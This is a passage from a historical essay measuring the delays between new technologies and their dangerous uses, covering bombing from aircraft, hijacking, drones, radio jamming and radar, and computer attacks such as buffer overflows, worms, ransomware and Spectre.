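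None of this counts as recognising that aeroplanes could be used for bombing. The Wright brothers were selling the aeroplane for scouting, and in 1917 Orville Wright still said he had never thought bombing was its most important function. *Episodes in the history of bombing* (2012) gives better evidence from August 1911, when André Michelin and his brother offered to sponsor a bombing contest in France to find out whether the aeroplane was only a reconnaissance device or could become a terrible weapon. Earlier records may well exist.

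Italy went to war with the Ottoman Empire that autumn and shipped nine aircraft to Libya. Captain Carlo Piazza flew a reconnaissance mission on 23 October, the first in wartime, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The World's First Warplane* (2011). On 1 November Second Lieutenant Giulio Gavotti took off with four bombs of about 1.5 kg each. He dropped three on a camp at the oasis of Ain Zara and the fourth on another oasis. By his own account, one of the three hit the camp. He wrote to his father that two boxes of bombs had arrived without instructions. He had fixed a padded leather case near his seat to hold them.

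Gavotti did not violate any ban. Three weeks later the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told Parliament that Italy had not signed the 1907 declaration and the Ottoman sultan had not ratified it (Hansard, 23 November 1911). Most of the Italian bombs missed, and the raids did little damage. As the war went on, the pilots increasingly dropped leaflets instead.

Aircraft were therefore first used in war 7 years and 10 months after the first flight, as soon as a country that had them went to war. Large-scale use came later. In 1910 the largest air fleet, France's, had 36 aircraft. By August 1914 Germany, Russia and France had 660 military aircraft between them, and air raids on cities became a regular part of the First World War.

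### Hijacking

Our World in Data's *Airline hijackings were once common but are very rare today* mentions suspected hijackings as early as 1919 and dates the first recorded one to 1931, when armed revolutionaries in Peru seized a plane. The first hijacking of a commercial airliner was in July 1948, when robbers tried to take over the *Miss Macao*, a Cathay Pacific flying boat. It crashed, killing 25 of the 26 people on board.

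Counted from 1903, the delay is about 16 years to the suspected hijacking of 1919, 27 to the first recorded hijacking and 45 to the first hijacking of an airliner. But regular passenger services hardly existed before 1919, so there were few passenger flights to take over. Counted from 1919, the delay is 12 years to the first recorded case and 29 to the first airliner. If the suspected case was real, there was no delay.

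Hijacking then stayed rare for another twenty years. Worldwide, there were never more than ten cases in a year before 1968, but there were 305 between 1968 and 1972. In the United States, hijackers seized only nine commercial flights from 1961 to 1967, according to Oxford University Press's *D.B. Cooper, Martin McNally, and the Golden Age of Skyjacking*. The table's figures for its first two years come from that account, and the rest come from the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Figure 3 Worldwide Civil Aviation Hijackings* (2011). The two sources differ by about one case in some years.

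| Year | US airliners | Foreign airliners |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 17 | No figure |
| 1969 | 40 | No figure |
| 1970 | 25 | 49 |
| 1971 | 25 | 30 |
| 1972 | 26 | 30 |
| 1973 | 2 | 20 |

Air travel grew far too slowly to account for the rise from one or two hijackings a year to forty, though more flights did mean more opportunities. Large jets probably contributed too, since American hijackings were almost unknown before them.

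Hijacking was also easy. Airlines almost never screened carry-on bags, and passengers could buy a ticket without identification. Airlines considered metal detectors but worried about annoying customers. Koerner (2013), in *The Skies Belong to Us*, describes an early compromise, a checklist of suspicious behaviour that would pick out no more than three travellers in a thousand for a check with a handheld detector.

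Security was already lax before 1968, though, so it doesn't explain why the surge began that year as well as it explains why a surge was possible. Publicity and imitation explain more of the timing. Nearly all the American hijackers of 1968 and 1969 wanted to go to Cuba, where the government treated the passengers like tourists. *Time* magazine advised hijacked travellers to relax and enjoy Havana. In June 1970 Arthur Barkley hijacked a flight to demand $100 million, which made hijacking a means of extortion. He was caught, but in November 1971 a man known as D.B. Cooper parachuted from an airliner with $200,000 and vanished. Five others tried to do the same in the first half of 1972.

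Holden used statistics to estimate how much American hijackings from 1968 to 1972 led to imitation. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) reports his results. Each successful hijacking for transport led to an average of 0.75 further attempts, with a median delay of 60 days, while each successful hijacking for extortion led to an average of two, with a median delay of 44 days. Failed attempts had no such effect. At two new attempts per success, the wave would have kept growing if every hijacker had succeeded, so the failures were important in containing it.

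Dugan and colleagues' own analysis of hijackings around the world supports the same pattern. They also found that new attempts became less likely after airports introduced metal detectors and posted police at checkpoints, and that fewer hijackers headed for Cuba once Cuba made hijacking a crime. The United States began screening all passengers in 1973. In an earlier study, Landes estimated that without screening and a higher risk of arrest, there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings from 1973 to 1976 than the 11 that took place.

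Effective official action therefore came five years after the surge began and 42 years after the first recorded hijacking. The danger was well known during those five years, because newspapers reported on it almost every week. The authorities and airlines were slow to act because screening was a nuisance and most hijackings hurt nobody. Most of the 305 hijackings worldwide from 1968 to 1972 ended without a death.

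The measures that worked on ordinary hijackers did not significantly reduce terrorist hijackings. Dugan and colleagues also note that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, counts a hijacking as successful in its data if the hijackers reach their destination and are not immediately arrested or killed. By that definition, the hijackings of 11 September 2001 were failures.

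### Airliners as weapons

In February 1974, 70 years after the Wrights' flight, an unemployed salesman named Samuel Byck made the first known attempt to use a hijacked airliner as a weapon. He planned to crash it into the White House and shot both pilots at Baltimore's airport, but the plane never left the gate.

The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the 2001 attacks for the US government, described how the idea of flying a plane into a building came up again in the 1990s. In 1994 an Algerian group hijacked an airliner at Algiers, probably to blow it up above Paris but possibly to fly it into the Eiffel Tower. Early in 1995 Abdul Hakim Murad, arrested in the Philippines over a plot to bomb airliners, told police that he and an accomplice had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters. In August 1998 American intelligence received an unconfirmed report that a group of Libyans hoped to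 crash a plane into the World Trade Center.

The idea was a small step from existing methods, since terrorists had already driven truck bombs into buildings. Yet it hardly reached the people responsible for aviation. After an airliner crashed off New York in 1996, President Clinton asked Vice President Al Gore to lead a commission on aviation security. The commission consulted experts inside and outside government and criticised lax passenger screening, but its report did not mention suicide hijackings and concentrated on bombs in aircraft, the method Murad had plotted to use.

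In August 1999 the FAA's intelligence office wrote a paper on the threat of a hijacking by Osama bin Laden's organisation, al-Qaeda, and named a "suicide hijacking operation" among the main scenarios. The analysts judged it unlikely because it would give the hijackers no chance to negotiate for the release of prisoners, and called it "an option of last resort". They were reasoning from the previous thirty years, in which most hijackers had wanted to go somewhere or get something, and so needed to survive. There was also recent intelligence that bin Laden was planning a hijacking to free prisoners. The analysts' judgement was reasonable on that evidence, but they assumed that the next hijackers would have the same aims as earlier ones.

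Before the attacks of 2001, someone proposed that NORAD, the command that defends North American airspace, hold an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas would crash into the Pentagon. The planners dropped the idea early on as unrealistic and as a distraction from their main subject, a war in Korea. NORAD did practise against other aircraft used as weapons, but unlike the domestic flights hijacked in 2001, these always came from abroad, which would have left time to identify the target and send up fighters.

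Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism chief, took the danger more seriously than most. In 1998 he ran a paper exercise in which terrorists loaded a small jet with explosives in Atlanta and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters but would need the president to authorise what the pilots could do, and they had no procedure for asking him. The exercise ended without a clear solution. Clarke told the Commission that he owed his awareness of the danger more to Tom Clancy's novels than to intelligence warnings.

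The attacks came more than six and a half years after Murad's statement and 27 years after Byck's attempt. The FAA paper shows that an official can recognize a danger without the agency formally recognizing it. The FAA had a written description of the danger two years before the attacks, but did not strengthen cockpit doors or prepare crews for hijackers who meant to die. During the earlier wave of hijackings, cabin crews had protected passengers by calming hijackers and negotiating with them, but this approach was little use against men who had nothing to negotiate.

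The Commission compared what officials did with a method for preventing surprise attacks that intelligence agencies had developed after Pearl Harbor, mostly with the Soviet Union in mind. It has four steps:

1. **Think about how an enemy might launch a surprise attack.** The CIA's Counterterrorist Center never analysed how terrorists might use an aircraft as a weapon. The Commission believes that such an analysis would soon have shown what the terrorists lacked, a suicide attacker who could fly a large jet.
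2. **Identify telltale signs of the most dangerous possibilities.** Terrorists training to fly large jets would have been one, but the center drew up no such list.
3. **Collect intelligence on those signs where feasible.** Nobody was told to look for them. In July 2001 an FBI report described possible terrorists taking aircraft training in Arizona, and in August the authorities arrested Zacarias Moussaoui after he behaved suspiciously at a Minnesota flight school. The CIA's director received a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", and it had no effect on warnings.
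4. **Prepare defences, or at least a way to get earlier warning.** Neither the intelligence agencies nor aviation security experts analysed defences inside the aircraft or against an aircraft under terrorist control.

The Commission concluded that these methods "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried". The missing requirement was a trained pilot, which was also the part of the plot easiest to see from outside, so the second step is the most persuasive part of the Commission's case. But it is hard to know whether analysts in 1999 would have picked out flight training from all the other signs they could have watched for.

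The Commission warned about hindsight, quoting the historian Roberta Wohlstetter on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear". Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijacking would have been one speculative theory among many, at a time when there were at least tens of thousands of threat warnings. Officials were also reading about plots to shoot down American aircraft with missiles and about bin Laden's interest in biological and radiological weapons. Listing only the warnings that came true therefore makes the danger look far more obvious than it was.

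Officials cannot be entirely excused, however, because they could have seen the value of a locked, reinforced cockpit door without knowing which warning was right. Such a door would have helped against several kinds of hijacking.

### Consumer drones

The delay was much shorter for small commercial drones. Hobbyists had flown radio-controlled aircraft for decades, but flying them took skill. The start of mass sales can reasonably be dated to January 2013, when the Chinese company DJI began selling the Phantom, a ready-to-fly drone with four rotors.

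The idea of using small remote-controlled aircraft as weapons is older than the mass sale of consumer drones. In the 1990s Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo sarin attack, bought remote-controlled helicopters for chemical attacks but crashed them. Non-state groups began using armed consumer drones in 2016. Footage from August of that year appeared to show Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, dropping small bombs from a drone in Syria. In October a booby-trapped Islamic State drone killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq, and within months the group was regularly dropping grenades from drones around Mosul. The first armed use came about three and a half years after consumer drones went on mass sale.

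Armies began using consumer drones on a large scale when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, nine years after the Phantom went on sale. Both sides used them to find targets and drop grenades, and DJI suspended sales in both countries that April. By 2024 Ukraine was acquiring more than a million small drones a year, many built to crash into their targets.

Drone attacks differed from the airliner attacks partly in what else the attackers needed. The plotters of the 2001 attacks had to find men willing to die and train some of them as pilots, and that training gave investigators something to notice. A consumer drone steadies itself in the air and doesn't endanger the attackers, so a group that already had grenades needed to do little more than buy a drone and practice.

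## How long did it take for radio to be jammed, intercepted and turned into radar?

In 1887 and 1888 the German physicist Heinrich Hertz produced radio waves in his laboratory, detected them a few metres away and found that metal reflects them. Jamming, interception and radar all depend on that physics. Commercial rivals and navies were jamming and intercepting radio signals by 1904. An inventor showed a crude ship detector that year, but Britain did not take up radar until 1935.

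The principle of radio dates from Hertz's experiments. According to *Christian Hülsmeyer and about the early days of radar inventions* (Bauer, 2005), Hertz thought nobody would detect the waves beyond some tens of metres. For signalling, the better starting date is 1896, when the Italian inventor Guglielmo Marconi brought a practical wireless telegraph to London. The table gives delays from both dates. Radar's delay is 31 years, counted from the ship detector of 1904.

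| Event | Date | Years from Hertz (1888) | Years from Marconi (1896) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper warns that signals could betray the sender | 1899 | 11 | 3 |
| Commercial rival jams signals | 1901 | 13 | 5 |
| Commercial rival intercepts signals | 1902 | 14 | 6 |
| Warship intercepts foreign naval signals | January 1904 | 16 | 8 |
| Navy jams signals in battle | April 1904 | 16 | 8 |
| Inventor shows ship detection by radio echo | May–June 1904 | 16 | 8 |
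| Britain takes up aircraft detection | 1935 | 47 | 39 |

### The armed forces' first sets

Marconi's first likely customers were the armed forces, which wanted a telegraph with no wires for an enemy to cut. He showed them his apparatus on Salisbury Plain, the army's training ground. According to *The Jigger*, a study of his fieldwork, both the War Office and the Royal Navy made confidentiality a condition of buying it.

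When the Boer War broke out in South Africa in October 1899, Marconi offered his radio system to the War Office and soon sent engineers with five sets. Satia (2010) writes that the sets worked badly, that Marconi publicly blamed the military authorities, and that the director of Army Telegraphs then withdrew them. The navy took them over for its blockade of Delagoa Bay, where they worked well enough that it bought about thirty more in July 1900.

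People saw the danger of wireless almost as soon as the armed forces took an interest in it. In August 1899 *The Times* warned that scattering a signal in all directions could compromise the sender in wartime more than careless use of a searchlight. The captain of HMS *Raccoon*, one of four ships that tried out Marconi sets off southern Africa in 1900, liked the equipment but wondered whether, near an enemy fleet, it would "tend to disclose the proximity of your presence" (Sigint Historian, *Preparing the Ground for Room 40*, 2024).

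Jamming had also been tried before. During the siege of Ladysmith, British troops flashed Morse code onto low clouds with searchlights, and the Boers pointed their own searchlights at the same clouds to confuse the message. This account comes from *A Century and a Half of EW*, a timeline by the Association of Old Crows, a professional society for electronic warfare.

### Why a radio signal is hard to protect

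Marconi's transmitters sent their signals in every direction, so anyone in range with a receiver could intercept them. Jamming them required only another transmitter, because a receiver responds to the sum of all the waves that reach its aerial. Signals weaken with distance, so a jammer's small transmitter in the next street can drown out a huge one 200 miles away.

Engineers hoped that tuning, which they called syntony, would solve both problems. A circuit with inductance *L* and capacitance *C* oscillates at a frequency

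f = 1 / (2π√(LC))

and a receiver with the same product *LC* responds most strongly to that frequency. But Marconi made his waves with an electric spark, and each burst died away quickly. A wave that dies away quickly is equivalent to a mixture of many frequencies, so it affects receivers tuned to any of them. Physicists knew of a closed circuit that oscillated for longer and so kept closer to one frequency, but it radiated too feebly to be useful over a distance. As Hong, in *Wireless*, explains, Marconi got round this in 1900 by linking a closed circuit to an open aerial, then tuning all four circuits, two in the transmitter and two in the receiver, to the same value of *LC*.

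This let his own stations work side by side, but it could not stop a rival from listening on the same frequency or using an old-fashioned spark transmitter whose waves covered a broad band.

The first radio jamming seems to have arisen from competition to report news. In September 1901 several firms used radio to report the America's Cup yacht races off New York. The Association of Old Crows says the American Wireless Telephone and Telegraph Company deliberately jammed Marconi's signals. Hong mentions interference involving three competitors but does not say it was deliberate. Alfred Price's *The evolution of electronic warfare equipment and techniques in the USA* (1985) also dates the first radio jamming in the United States to 1901, so the year is more certain than the motive.

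### Maskelyne and Marconi

Marconi claimed that his wireless messages were private. In February 1902 he challenged two experts, William Preece and Oliver Lodge, to intercept them within about a week, and offered them the use of a nearby Marconi station. The trade journal *The Electrician* called the terms unfair, and neither man took up the challenge.

Nevil Maskelyne, a stage magician and self-taught electrician, intercepted Marconi's wireless messages uninvited in 1902. He had tried to develop a wireless system for the insurers at Lloyd's of London, who then signed a contract with Marconi. New reports in *History's first public hack* that the Eastern Telegraph Company, whose undersea cables Marconi threatened to make obsolete, hired Maskelyne to test Marconi's system. Maskelyne set up at Porthcurno in Cornwall, 18 miles from Marconi's giant station at Poldhu, and picked up its messages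 with a 25-foot aerial on a scaffold pole. He published the printed tapes and wrote that the problem was not how to intercept the signals but how to deal with "their enormous excess of energy".

The Marconi Company called the tapes forgeries. It also argued that an expert could tap a cable too, and that the real issue was interference between stations. But in February 1903 Marconi still told a newspaper that "no other that is not similarly tuned can tap my messages". Even if that were true, a rival could have intercepted the messages by tuning his receiver to match.

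That March the company tried to settle the question of interference. Its scientific adviser, the physicist John Ambrose Fleming, had Poldhu and a small station beside it send different messages at the same time. Two receivers six miles away separated the messages without a mistake. Fleming used sealed envelopes so that Marconi could not know the messages in advance. But both transmitters were tuned Marconi sets, so the test did not show whether an outsider with cruder equipment could interfere.

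Fleming lectured on tuning at the Royal Institution in London on 4 June 1903 and planned to receive a message from Marconi during the talk. Maskelyne set up a simple spark transmitter in his father's theatre nearby. Shortly before the message was due, the receiver began to print the word "rats" over and over, followed by a rhyme about a young fellow of Italy who "diddled the public". Maskelyne stopped just before Marconi's message came through. The date of 4 June comes from Hong, while New, who works at the Royal Institution, gives 12 June. Hong's date must be closer, because *The Times* printed Fleming's letter of complaint on 11 June.

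Fleming called the interference "scientific hooliganism". He was so sure of the tuning that he thought someone must have sent a strong current through the ground. In a reply quoted in *Interesting Marconigrams*, an article in a New Zealand newspaper that August, Maskelyne said he had used "a simple untuned radiator". He argued that Fleming's complaint disproved the company's claims, because if they had been true, Fleming would never have noticed any interference.

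Maskelyne's stunt damaged only reputations, so it was closer to a test than to a dangerous use. His motives were mixed, since he had lost business to Marconi and had worked for a cable company, but the result did not depend on them because anyone with a spark coil could have repeated it.

### Interception and jamming in war

Navies were doing both within a year. In January 1904, as Russia and Japan moved towards war, HMS *Diana* picked up a Russian message at Suez about the Russian fleet's mobilisation. This may be the first time a warship intercepted a foreign power's wireless signals. The Association of Old Crows calls it the first recorded wireless interception of any kind, but Maskelyne's tapes are older. British ships in Chinese waters also overheard a Russian admiral that year. Their commander thought the messages unimportant but reported that a warring country's signals "could be and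 probably would be intercepted".

In April 1904 the Japanese cruisers *Nisshin* and *Kasuga* were using radio to coordinate the shelling of the Russian fleet at Port Arthur in Manchuria. Operators on the battleship *Pobeda* and at a station on shore jammed them, according to an account reprinted in *Russia invented electronic warfare* (Nielsen, 2021). The evidence that the jamming worked comes from a Russian rear admiral, who had reason to see it as a success. The war is probably the main reason the jamming happened when it did, because both sides at Port Arthur had working radio. In the earlier Boer War, the British had little to jam, because the Boers owned only a few German-made wireless sets, which Marconi said were unworkable.

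Few outsiders learned much from the episode. The Diplomat's *Siege of Port Arthur* (2014) lists radio jamming among the new methods that most Western observers of the war overlooked. British naval planners did little with jamming because it would also block their own signals.

The Admiralty took interception more seriously. In 1904 it told its ships to send in copies of any foreign messages they picked up, though it expected little from them. For its 1902 exercises it had forbidden either fleet to act on intercepted messages alone, reasoning that an enemy's signals would probably be unintelligible in a real battle. In 1907 the director of naval intelligence and the head of the navy's radio service both doubted that anyone could ever break coded radio traffic.

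From 1908, an official named Charles Rotter collected German naval messages. In 1910 the British navy could read one German code for about four months, probably because someone had obtained the codebook. But when the Admiralty mobilised its war room on 30 July 1914, it dropped the section that had studied intercepts during manoeuvres.

On 5 August 1914 a British ship cut five German cables in the English Channel, which forced Germany to send urgent messages abroad by radio. Westwood, in *Electronic Warfare and Signals Intelligence at the Outset of World War I*, thinks the planners may not have foreseen how much intelligence this would bring them. The Admiralty's codebreaking unit, Room 40, was at work by 8 November, after the capture of a German codebook, and solved an estimated 15,000 German messages. The navy had known for ten years that it could intercept foreign signals before it set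 up an organisation to exploit them. It had misjudged the codes, and could have tested that judgement in peacetime.

### Hülsmeyer's ship detector

On 30 April 1904, Christian Hülsmeyer, a 22-year-old German inventor, applied to patent a device to prevent collisions at sea. A transmitter would send out radio waves, and a receiver beside it, shielded from the direct signal, would respond only to waves reflected off a metal object.

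On 17 May he demonstrated it in the courtyard of a Cologne hotel. Waves bounced off a metal gate about ten metres away, and the receiver lit a bulb and set off cartridges. On 9 June he tried it on a small steamer in Rotterdam harbour in front of representatives of the main Atlantic shipping lines. The minutes of their conference record that the apparatus worked immediately whenever a vessel passed.

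The military use was recognized almost immediately. On 11 June, a Dutch newspaper reported that the invention might matter in future wars because metal objects above and below the water reflect the waves. The writer was right about ships but wrong about objects under water, since seawater absorbs radio waves. As with Doughty's chlorine shell, the long delay came after someone had written the idea down.

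The shipping lines were interested, and the Holland-America Line agreed to a second trial over longer distances. If it went well, the company would put the device on a liner to New York. The trial, off the Hook of Holland, failed. Bauer dates it to the autumn of 1904, while Colin (2004), in *Radar Innovation and Proofs from C.Hülsmeyer*, dates it to 1905. At the next conference, in London in June 1905, one delegate said the principle itself was wrong. The German radio company Telefunken declined to buy the patents, and Hülsmeyer dissolved his firm that October. Meanwhile, the Holland-America Line began leasing equipment to hear underwater warning bells, which carried for more than ten miles.

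### Why radar took another 31 years

One explanation for the delay is that nobody needed radar before bombers threatened cities. This fits the British story well. Early in 1935 the Air Ministry asked Robert Watson-Watt, who ran a government radio laboratory, whether a "death ray" of radio waves could disable an aircraft or its crew. His assistant Arnold Wilkins calculated that such a weapon would need far too much power, but that an aircraft should reflect enough energy for a receiver to detect. On 26 February they used a BBC transmitter at Daventry to detect a bomber about eight miles away.

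But other people had needed radar long before that. Shipping lines wanted to avoid collisions in fog, and in February 1904 Japanese destroyers had surprised the Russian fleet at Port Arthur by night. Airships and aeroplanes bombed cities during the First World War, but nobody built a working radar. In February 1916 two German inventors, Richard Scherl and Hans Dominik, offered their navy a different radio-echo device. Sieche's *German Naval Radar* says the navy rejected it as unimportant to the war effort. There seems to be no record of a navy refusing Hülsmeyer's machine.

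The other explanation, that the apparatus was too weak, accounts better for the early years. The waves spread out on the way to the target, and the echo spreads out again on the way back, so at long range the power returned from a given target falls with the fourth power of the distance:

echo power ∝ 1 / R⁴

A ship at 3 km returns about 800,000 times less power than the same ship at 100 metres. Colin estimates that the metal plate in Hülsmeyer's patent would have cut the direct signal by a factor of 10 to 100, whereas detecting a ship some miles away required a factor of 1,000 or more. He thinks the documented tests show only that the device detected metal plates at very short range.

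Hülsmeyer's receiver also had no proper tuning, partly because Marconi and the German physicist Ferdinand Braun held the main patents. It could therefore respond to any strong signal nearby, the weakness Maskelyne had exploited. Bauer suspects that coastal radio stations contributed to the failure at the Hook of Holland, though no detailed record of the trial survives.

The device also could not measure distance at first. Hülsmeyer later proposed tilting the beam until the echo was strongest, then calculating the distance from the angle and the height of the mast. But with the apparatus 20 metres above the sea, the angles for ships at 2 km and 3 km differ by only about a fifth of a degree, and his beam was probably tens of degrees wide. Later radars timed the echo instead. An echo from 3 km returns in 20 millionths of a second, far too quickly for Hülsmeyer's receiver, which needed a mechanical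 tap to reset it after each signal.

Radar needed the vacuum tube, which could amplify faint signals and generate steady waves. Fleming invented an early form in 1904, but engineers did not use tubes as amplifiers until the 1910s. By the mid-1920s the American physicists Gregory Breit and Merle Tuve could time radio echoes from the upper atmosphere. Inadequate equipment therefore seems enough to explain roughly the first twenty of the 31 years.

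Lack of urgency probably explains much of the final ten-year delay before radar, but not necessarily all of it, since an aeroplane is a far smaller reflector than the upper atmosphere and so harder to detect, and equipment kept improving. France, Britain, the United States and Germany all took up the idea at about the same time, but all four had both better equipment and bombers to worry about, so the timing doesn't help to separate the two explanations.

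In May 1938, British aircraft carried out jamming tests against the Chain Home radar stations, which were still being built along the east coast. Britain was looking for the same weakness that had embarrassed Marconi.

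## How long do dangerous uses of computers, and flaws in them, stay hidden?

Unlike radar, which had to wait for the vacuum tube, attacks on computers have often needed no new part, because the weakness was already in machines that people used every day. Computing also has thousands of dated cases, which gas and aircraft do not. Programmers keep a record of every change to their code, so researchers can often work out when a flaw entered a program and when somebody found it.

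### Memory overflows

A memory overflow happens when a program writes input into a fixed space without checking that it fits, and the excess spills into neighbouring memory. If the excess overwrites data that controls what the program does next, whoever supplied the input can take over the program. This became dangerous once people who did not trust each other shared a computer. In November 1961, MIT demonstrated an early time-sharing system, which let several people use one machine at once, so 1961 is a reasonable date for when the danger appeared.

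In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, an October 1972 report for the US Air Force, the consultant James P. Anderson explained how a routine that fails to check addresses could let a user overwrite part of the operating system and "seize control of the machine".

The first famous attack came sixteen years later, on 2 November 1988, when Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the internet. Its methods of entry included overflowing memory in a common Unix utility and guessing weak passwords. Morris designed it to check whether a machine already had a copy, but to ignore a positive answer one time in seven, in case administrators faked it. That was far too often, and so many copies built up that machines slowed to a halt. The usual estimate is that the worm reached 6,000 computers, a tenth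 of the internet, though that number began as a guess.

Morris said he meant no damage, so his worm is a doubtful example of a dangerous use. In 1991 an appeals court upheld his conviction because the law required only that he intended the unauthorised access. Officials recognised the problem quickly, and within weeks of the worm's release the US Defense Department's research agency had set up an emergency response team for computer security at Carnegie Mellon University.

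Attackers did not widely exploit buffer overflows until the later 1990s, after a detailed public guide appeared in 1996. In 2000, Cowan and colleagues called overflows "the vulnerability of the decade" in the title of a survey.

Ignorance explains little of this, since Anderson's readers included the people responsible for military computers, and they also had a defence. Karger and Schell, who had tested the security of the Multics operating system for the Air Force in the 1970s, wrote in *Thirty Years Later* (2002) that Multics had largely avoided overflows, partly because its programming language kept track of how long each piece of text could be. C, the language used to write Unix and much of the early internet's software, does not. The industry adopted the riskier technology even though its danger was documented, probably because C was fast and ran on cheap machines.

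### Self-copying programs

The mathematician John von Neumann lectured in 1949 on how a machine could build copies of itself. In 1971 Bob Thomas, an engineer at the research firm BBN, wrote a program called Creeper. It moved between computers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and printed a message on each. His colleague Ray Tomlinson wrote a version that copied itself, then a second program to find and delete it.

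The novelist John Brunner saw the danger as early as 1975, when he published *The Shockwave Rider*, in which a "tapeworm" spreads through a government's network and nobody can remove it. The novel is better evidence of recognition than most fiction because Brunner named both the capability and the use. Shoch and Hupp, two researchers at Xerox, borrowed the name for their "worm" programs, which spread work across idle computers at night. In a 1982 paper, they described how a copy of the program became corrupted and they came in one morning to find about a hundred crashed machines.

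In November 1983 Fred Cohen, a graduate student in California, ran five trials of a computer virus on a shared Unix machine. In each trial, the virus gave him complete control of the system in less than an hour. In Goldstein and Sastry's terms, Cohen had shown performance as well as plausibility. When he announced the results, the administrators banned further experiments, and administrators of other systems refused to let him test theirs, although these administrators were the best placed to learn from his work.

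Viruses were spreading on personal computers by 1986, and Morris's worm followed two years later. The worm came 39 years after von Neumann's theory but only 17 years after Creeper. It needed a large network, which didn't exist in 1971. The ARPANET then connected a few dozen computers, run by people who mostly knew one another, whereas the internet connected about 60,000 by 1988.

### Extortion by encryption

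In December 1989 a biologist named Joseph Popp posted about 20,000 floppy disks offering information about AIDS to magazine subscribers and people who had attended an AIDS conference. After a computer had restarted about 90 times, the program on the disk scrambled the computer's file names and displayed a demand for $189, payable to a post office box in Panama. The scheme was poor because the program contained the key needed to undo the damage, which an analyst extracted to give victims a free repair tool, and because police could easily find a postal address.

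Adam Young and Moti Yung solved the first of these problems in *Cryptovirology*, which they presented at a security conference in May 1996. Public-key encryption, in practical form since 1977, uses one key to lock a message and a different one to unlock it. If a hostile program carries only the locking key, its victims can't extract the unlocking key from it and have to get it from the attacker. Young and Yung built a working example and discussed defences.

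By 2006 criminals were using this method in a program called Gpcode, though a Russian antivirus company recovered its early keys. Use of the method boomed with digital currency. Bitcoin began operating in January 2009, and in September 2013 criminals began using a program called CryptoLocker to demand ransoms in bitcoin. The analysis firm Chainalysis estimated that ransom payments in 2023 totaled more than $1 billion.

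The warning of 1996 therefore came ten years before the method's first known criminal use and 17 years before it became common. In 2017 Young and Yung published a retrospective subtitled *The Birth, Neglect, and Explosion of Ransomware*. "Neglect" is fair, but in 1996 it would have been hard to say when the danger would become urgent, because that depended on a way of paying that nobody had yet built. Digital currency may not be the only reason the method spread, since far more people and companies were online by 2013, with more to lose.

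### Processor speculation

Modern processors save time by predicting which instructions a program will need next and running them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces of the work remain in the cache, a small store of fast memory. Another program can sometimes infer secret data by timing how long reads from the cache take.

Speculative execution was common by the mid-1990s, and Intel's Pentium Pro brought it to ordinary computers in November 1995. In May of that year, Sibert, Porras and Lindell had warned in *The Intel 80x86 Processor Architecture* that programs could leak information through cache timing, but they did not connect this with speculative execution. Both parts of the attack were therefore public by the end of 1995, but nobody is known to have combined them for almost 22 years.

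Several people then found the problem within months of each other. Jann Horn, a researcher at Google, reported it to the chipmakers on 1 June 2017, and other researchers in the United States, Germany and Austria found parts of it independently. In July the German security researcher Anders Fogh published *Negative Result*, which described his failed attempt at a similar attack, though he still thought one might be possible. Years of research into cache timing had probably led them all to the same idea.

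The companies planned to announce the flaws, called Meltdown and Spectre, on 9 January 2018, but had to do so on 3 January because outsiders had noticed unusual and hurried changes to Linux, the open-source operating system. Missing physics papers had tipped off Soviet scientists in much the same way.

No well-documented criminal attack of any size used either flaw in the years that followed. Such attacks are difficult, and criminals have easier ways into most computers. The danger went unrecognised for a long time, but the delay seems to have done the public little harm.

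The table gives each delay in years from appearance. For encryption, it covers only the public-key method, so it leaves out Popp's disks.

| Attack | Appearance | Recognition | First use | Common use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory overflow | 1961 | 1972 (11) | 1988 (27) | Late 1990s (about 35) |
| Self-copying program | 1971 | 1975 (4) | 1986–88 (15–17) | About 2000 (29) |
| Extortion by public-key encryption | 1977 | 1996 (19) | 2006 (29) | 2013 (36) |
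| Leak through processor speculation | 1995 | 2017 (22) | None well documented | None |

### How long single flaws survive

WannaCry, a self-copying program that struck on 12 May 2017, combined three of these four methods. It entered Windows computers through a memory flaw, encrypted their files and demanded payment in Bitcoin. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. The methods were old by then, but the public had only recently learned of the flaw. According to the *Washington Post*, the US National Security Agency had secretly used it for more than five years. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked the agency's tool in April, and the attack came 59 days after the fix.

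A single flaw is a small example of a latent capability, because the program allows the attack before anyone finds it. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) likewise describes the vulnerability as the existence of the flaw, rather than the specific attack that somebody finds. Flaws also provide the only large samples in the history of dangerous uses, because there are so many of them.

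In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the research institute RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) used rare data to measure how long flaws stay secret. A private group that finds flaws and writes attacks that exploit them gave Ablon and Bogart records of 207 such attacks, covering 2002 to 2016. They measured the time from the group's discovery of each flaw to its public disclosure. To include flaws that were still secret, they used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial.

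On average, a flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. WannaCry's flaw was therefore fairly typical. Nothing that Ablon and Bogart recorded about a flaw, such as its type, reliably predicted how long it would stay secret.

They also estimated how often outsiders find the same flaw. In a typical year, outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the group's secret flaws. This is a discovery rate, the chance per year that a dangerous use not yet found will be found. If that chance were the same for every flaw in every year, a quarter of the flaws would take almost five years to become public:

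time for a quarter to become public = ln(0.75) / ln(1 − 0.057) ≈ 4.9 years

The observed figure was a year and a half, so Ablon and Bogart's numbers do not fit a single constant rate. One likely reason is that the 5.7 per cent describes a whole stockpile, which contains many old flaws that had already proved hard to find, while the survival figures follow each flaw from the day the group found it. Some flaws are easy to find and are found early, while the rest last for a long time.

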